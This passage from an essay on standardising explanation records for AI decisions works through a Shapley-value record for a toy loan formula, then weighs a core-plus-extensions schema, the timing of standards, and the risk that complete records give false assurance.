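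| Model identity | Loan Score 1.0; formula x₁ × x₂; SHA-256 hash of the formula file 7be1… (shortened here; the record holds all 64 characters); no safeguards or other models involved |
| Input | x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, stored in full |
| Method | Shapley values with a single baseline, calculated exactly over both orders; software version 1.2; baseline (0, 0), because zero is the lowest possible value of each input; no random sampling |
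| Execution settings | FP64 on an ordinary processor, for both the decision and the explanation |
| Raw result | Score 6 in both runs; baseline score 0; shares 3 for x₁ and 3 for x₂ |
| Range under alternatives | Baseline (0, 0): 3 and 3. Baseline (1, 0): 1.5 and 4.5. Baseline (2, 0): 0 and 6. The claim holds for all three. |
| Faithfulness test | Replace one input at a time with 1. The score falls by 3 for x₁ and by 4 for x₂, which agrees with the claim. A random ranking of the two inputs would agree half the time. |
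| Author, access and redactions | A. Jansen, the bank's internal auditor, March 9, 2026; full access to the formula and application; applicant's name withheld as personal data, held by the bank, with no effect on the claim |
| Expiry | Any new version of the formula; any reported fault in software version 1.2; deletion of the application file on March 31, 2033 |

The auditor's main analysis gave the two inputs equal shares, but "both inputs mattered equally" holds for only one of the three baselines. Because the results varied across baselines, the auditor chose a weaker claim that holds for all three.

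Another institution can check the arithmetic without contacting the bank. The shares must add up to the score minus the baseline score, which is 6 − 0 = 6 for each baseline listed. In the faithfulness test, replacing x₁ lowers the score by 3, to 1 × 3 = 3, and replacing x₂ lowers it by 4, to 2 × 1 = 2. The test is weak because a random guess would pass it half the time, but the reader can see that from the record.

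A real credit model would need a longer record, with hundreds of inputs and probably several files. For a hosted language model, several of the identity entries would be "unknown".

### A small core or one full schema

A standards body could put every field for every method into one schema. All records would have the same layout, and no company could pick a lenient version. But most fields would be irrelevant to any one explanation. An analyst recording a Shapley value would have to mark the fields for circuits, edited inputs and chatbot rationales "not applicable", and readers who see dozens of such entries may overlook the one that matters. Analysts also couldn't record a new method until the body published a new edition of the whole schema.

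The alternative is a small core that every record shares, with an extension for each method. NIST's draft has such a mechanism. Anyone may write a "profile" that adds fields to the basic template or makes an optional field compulsory, but a profile may not relax or contradict the template. Fields can also be compulsory under stated conditions.

The ten fields would be the core of an explanation record. An extension for Shapley values would require the variant, the baseline, the treatment of negative values and, if the software samples at random, the seed. An extension for attribution graphs would require a hash of the transcoder, the pruning thresholds and the source of each label. An institution that had never seen the method could still learn from the core which model, input and author were involved.

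If two banks write separate Shapley extensions, their field names may not match, as with Neuronpedia's free-form settings. A public register with one maintained, versioned extension per method would limit such mismatches. NIST's draft requires anyone who claims conformity to state whether they followed the basic template or a particular profile, and explanation records should have the same rule. A record with no registered extension could still use the core, but its author could not claim that the method field was complete.

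The core with extensions is the better design, mainly because methods differ so much in what information is needed to rerun them. It also suits different levels of access. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, asked NIST for tiered documentation and better protection of proprietary information. With separate parts, a developer could publish the core and show the graph of the model's internal features only to a regulator.

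### Whether to wait for better methods

There is a reasonable case for waiting to set a standard. Circuit analyses of one small model produced contradictory claims, explanation tools gave conflicting explanations for credit refusals, and the common faithfulness tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. A standard written now might give weak methods official status. Companies would build software around it and resist later changes. NIST's decision to leave out whole systems shows that a standards body can sensibly postpone part of a subject.

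But, as with the AI Act's forms, the weakness of current explanation methods is a poor argument against a format that doesn't depend on any one of them. Much of the information an auditor needs is also easy to save at the time but impossible to recover later, however good the methods become.

The delay could also be long. IEEE's project began in 2021, and its extension runs to the end of 2027, four weeks after the AI Act's postponed duties for credit systems take effect. Even then, the project's current scope doesn't require it to produce a file format. NIST accepted comments on its draft until September 16, 2026, and the next revision may be final. The text will then go to a US committee that may propose it to ISO and IEC, where it would have to be negotiated. Companies subject to the AI Act will have to choose how to keep records before that process ends.

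A sensible compromise is to standardise the fields now and set pass marks later. Software could already require entries for the model, input, method, raw result and author. The range and faithfulness fields would hold results or the reason there are none, without a general threshold. Qiao and colleagues could set thresholds because they had one task and had chosen suitable tests for each kind of finding. A threshold for all explanations would require agreement on which faithfulness test to use, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Each record should also include the schema version, so that old records remain readable when the fields change.

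### When a complete record is wrong

The most serious objection to a common record is that people may trust it because it is complete. CDT (2024), a US digital rights group, points out that complete documentation may never reach the people who need it, and that published documents may omit the most relevant details even when a company has recorded them internally. Solozobov observes that organisations can follow a US government security standard's rules on what audit logs must contain and still produce only evidence of compliance.

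The loan record has an entry in every field, its sums are right, and its claim holds under each declared alternative. But the auditor never tried the baseline (0, 1), which reverses the claim. The score at that baseline is 0 × 1 = 0. Changing x₁ first adds 2, after which x₂ adds 4. Changing x₂ first adds 0, after which x₁ adds 6. The shares are therefore (2 + 6)/2 = 4 for x₁ and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 for x₂. Whether (0, 1) is a defensible baseline depends on what the inputs mean, so a software check that every field is filled in cannot settle it.

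Besides finding blank fields, automated checks can recompute hashes, add up attributions and confirm that a stated range contains the main result. When the Calibrated Explanations library saves a record, it checks that each prediction lies between its bounds, which the schema cannot enforce. A tool from Lan and colleagues goes further by using a language model to check a written explanation of a circuit for evidence on each item of a list. This could catch an omission, but an invented test result might also pass.

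The record should also include failed checks. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* blocks the PDF and email versions of a report that contains errors but always saves the working files, so the engineer can see what went wrong. The engineer can override the block by giving a justification, which the tool stores word for word. The tool accepts any justification that isn't empty, so someone still has to read the justifications.

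The best protection is to rerun some of the records. Assuming a rerun always reveals a fault, an auditor who reruns 60 records chosen at random has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record if 5% of the bank's records are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 45%, so the auditor would need a larger sample. But rerunning the loan record with the bank's own settings would reproduce it exactly, including its omission. The auditor should therefore add some alternatives that the bank did not choose or know about in advance.

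Regulators can reduce false assurance by calling a record "complete" when it passes the automated checks and "verified" only when someone else has rerun and challenged it. Writing down the baselines also makes an incomplete set easier to challenge. Because the record lists the three baselines the bank used, an auditor can object that the bank left out (0, 1). If the bank had written only "x₂ was the main reason" in a letter, the auditor would have had nothing to test.
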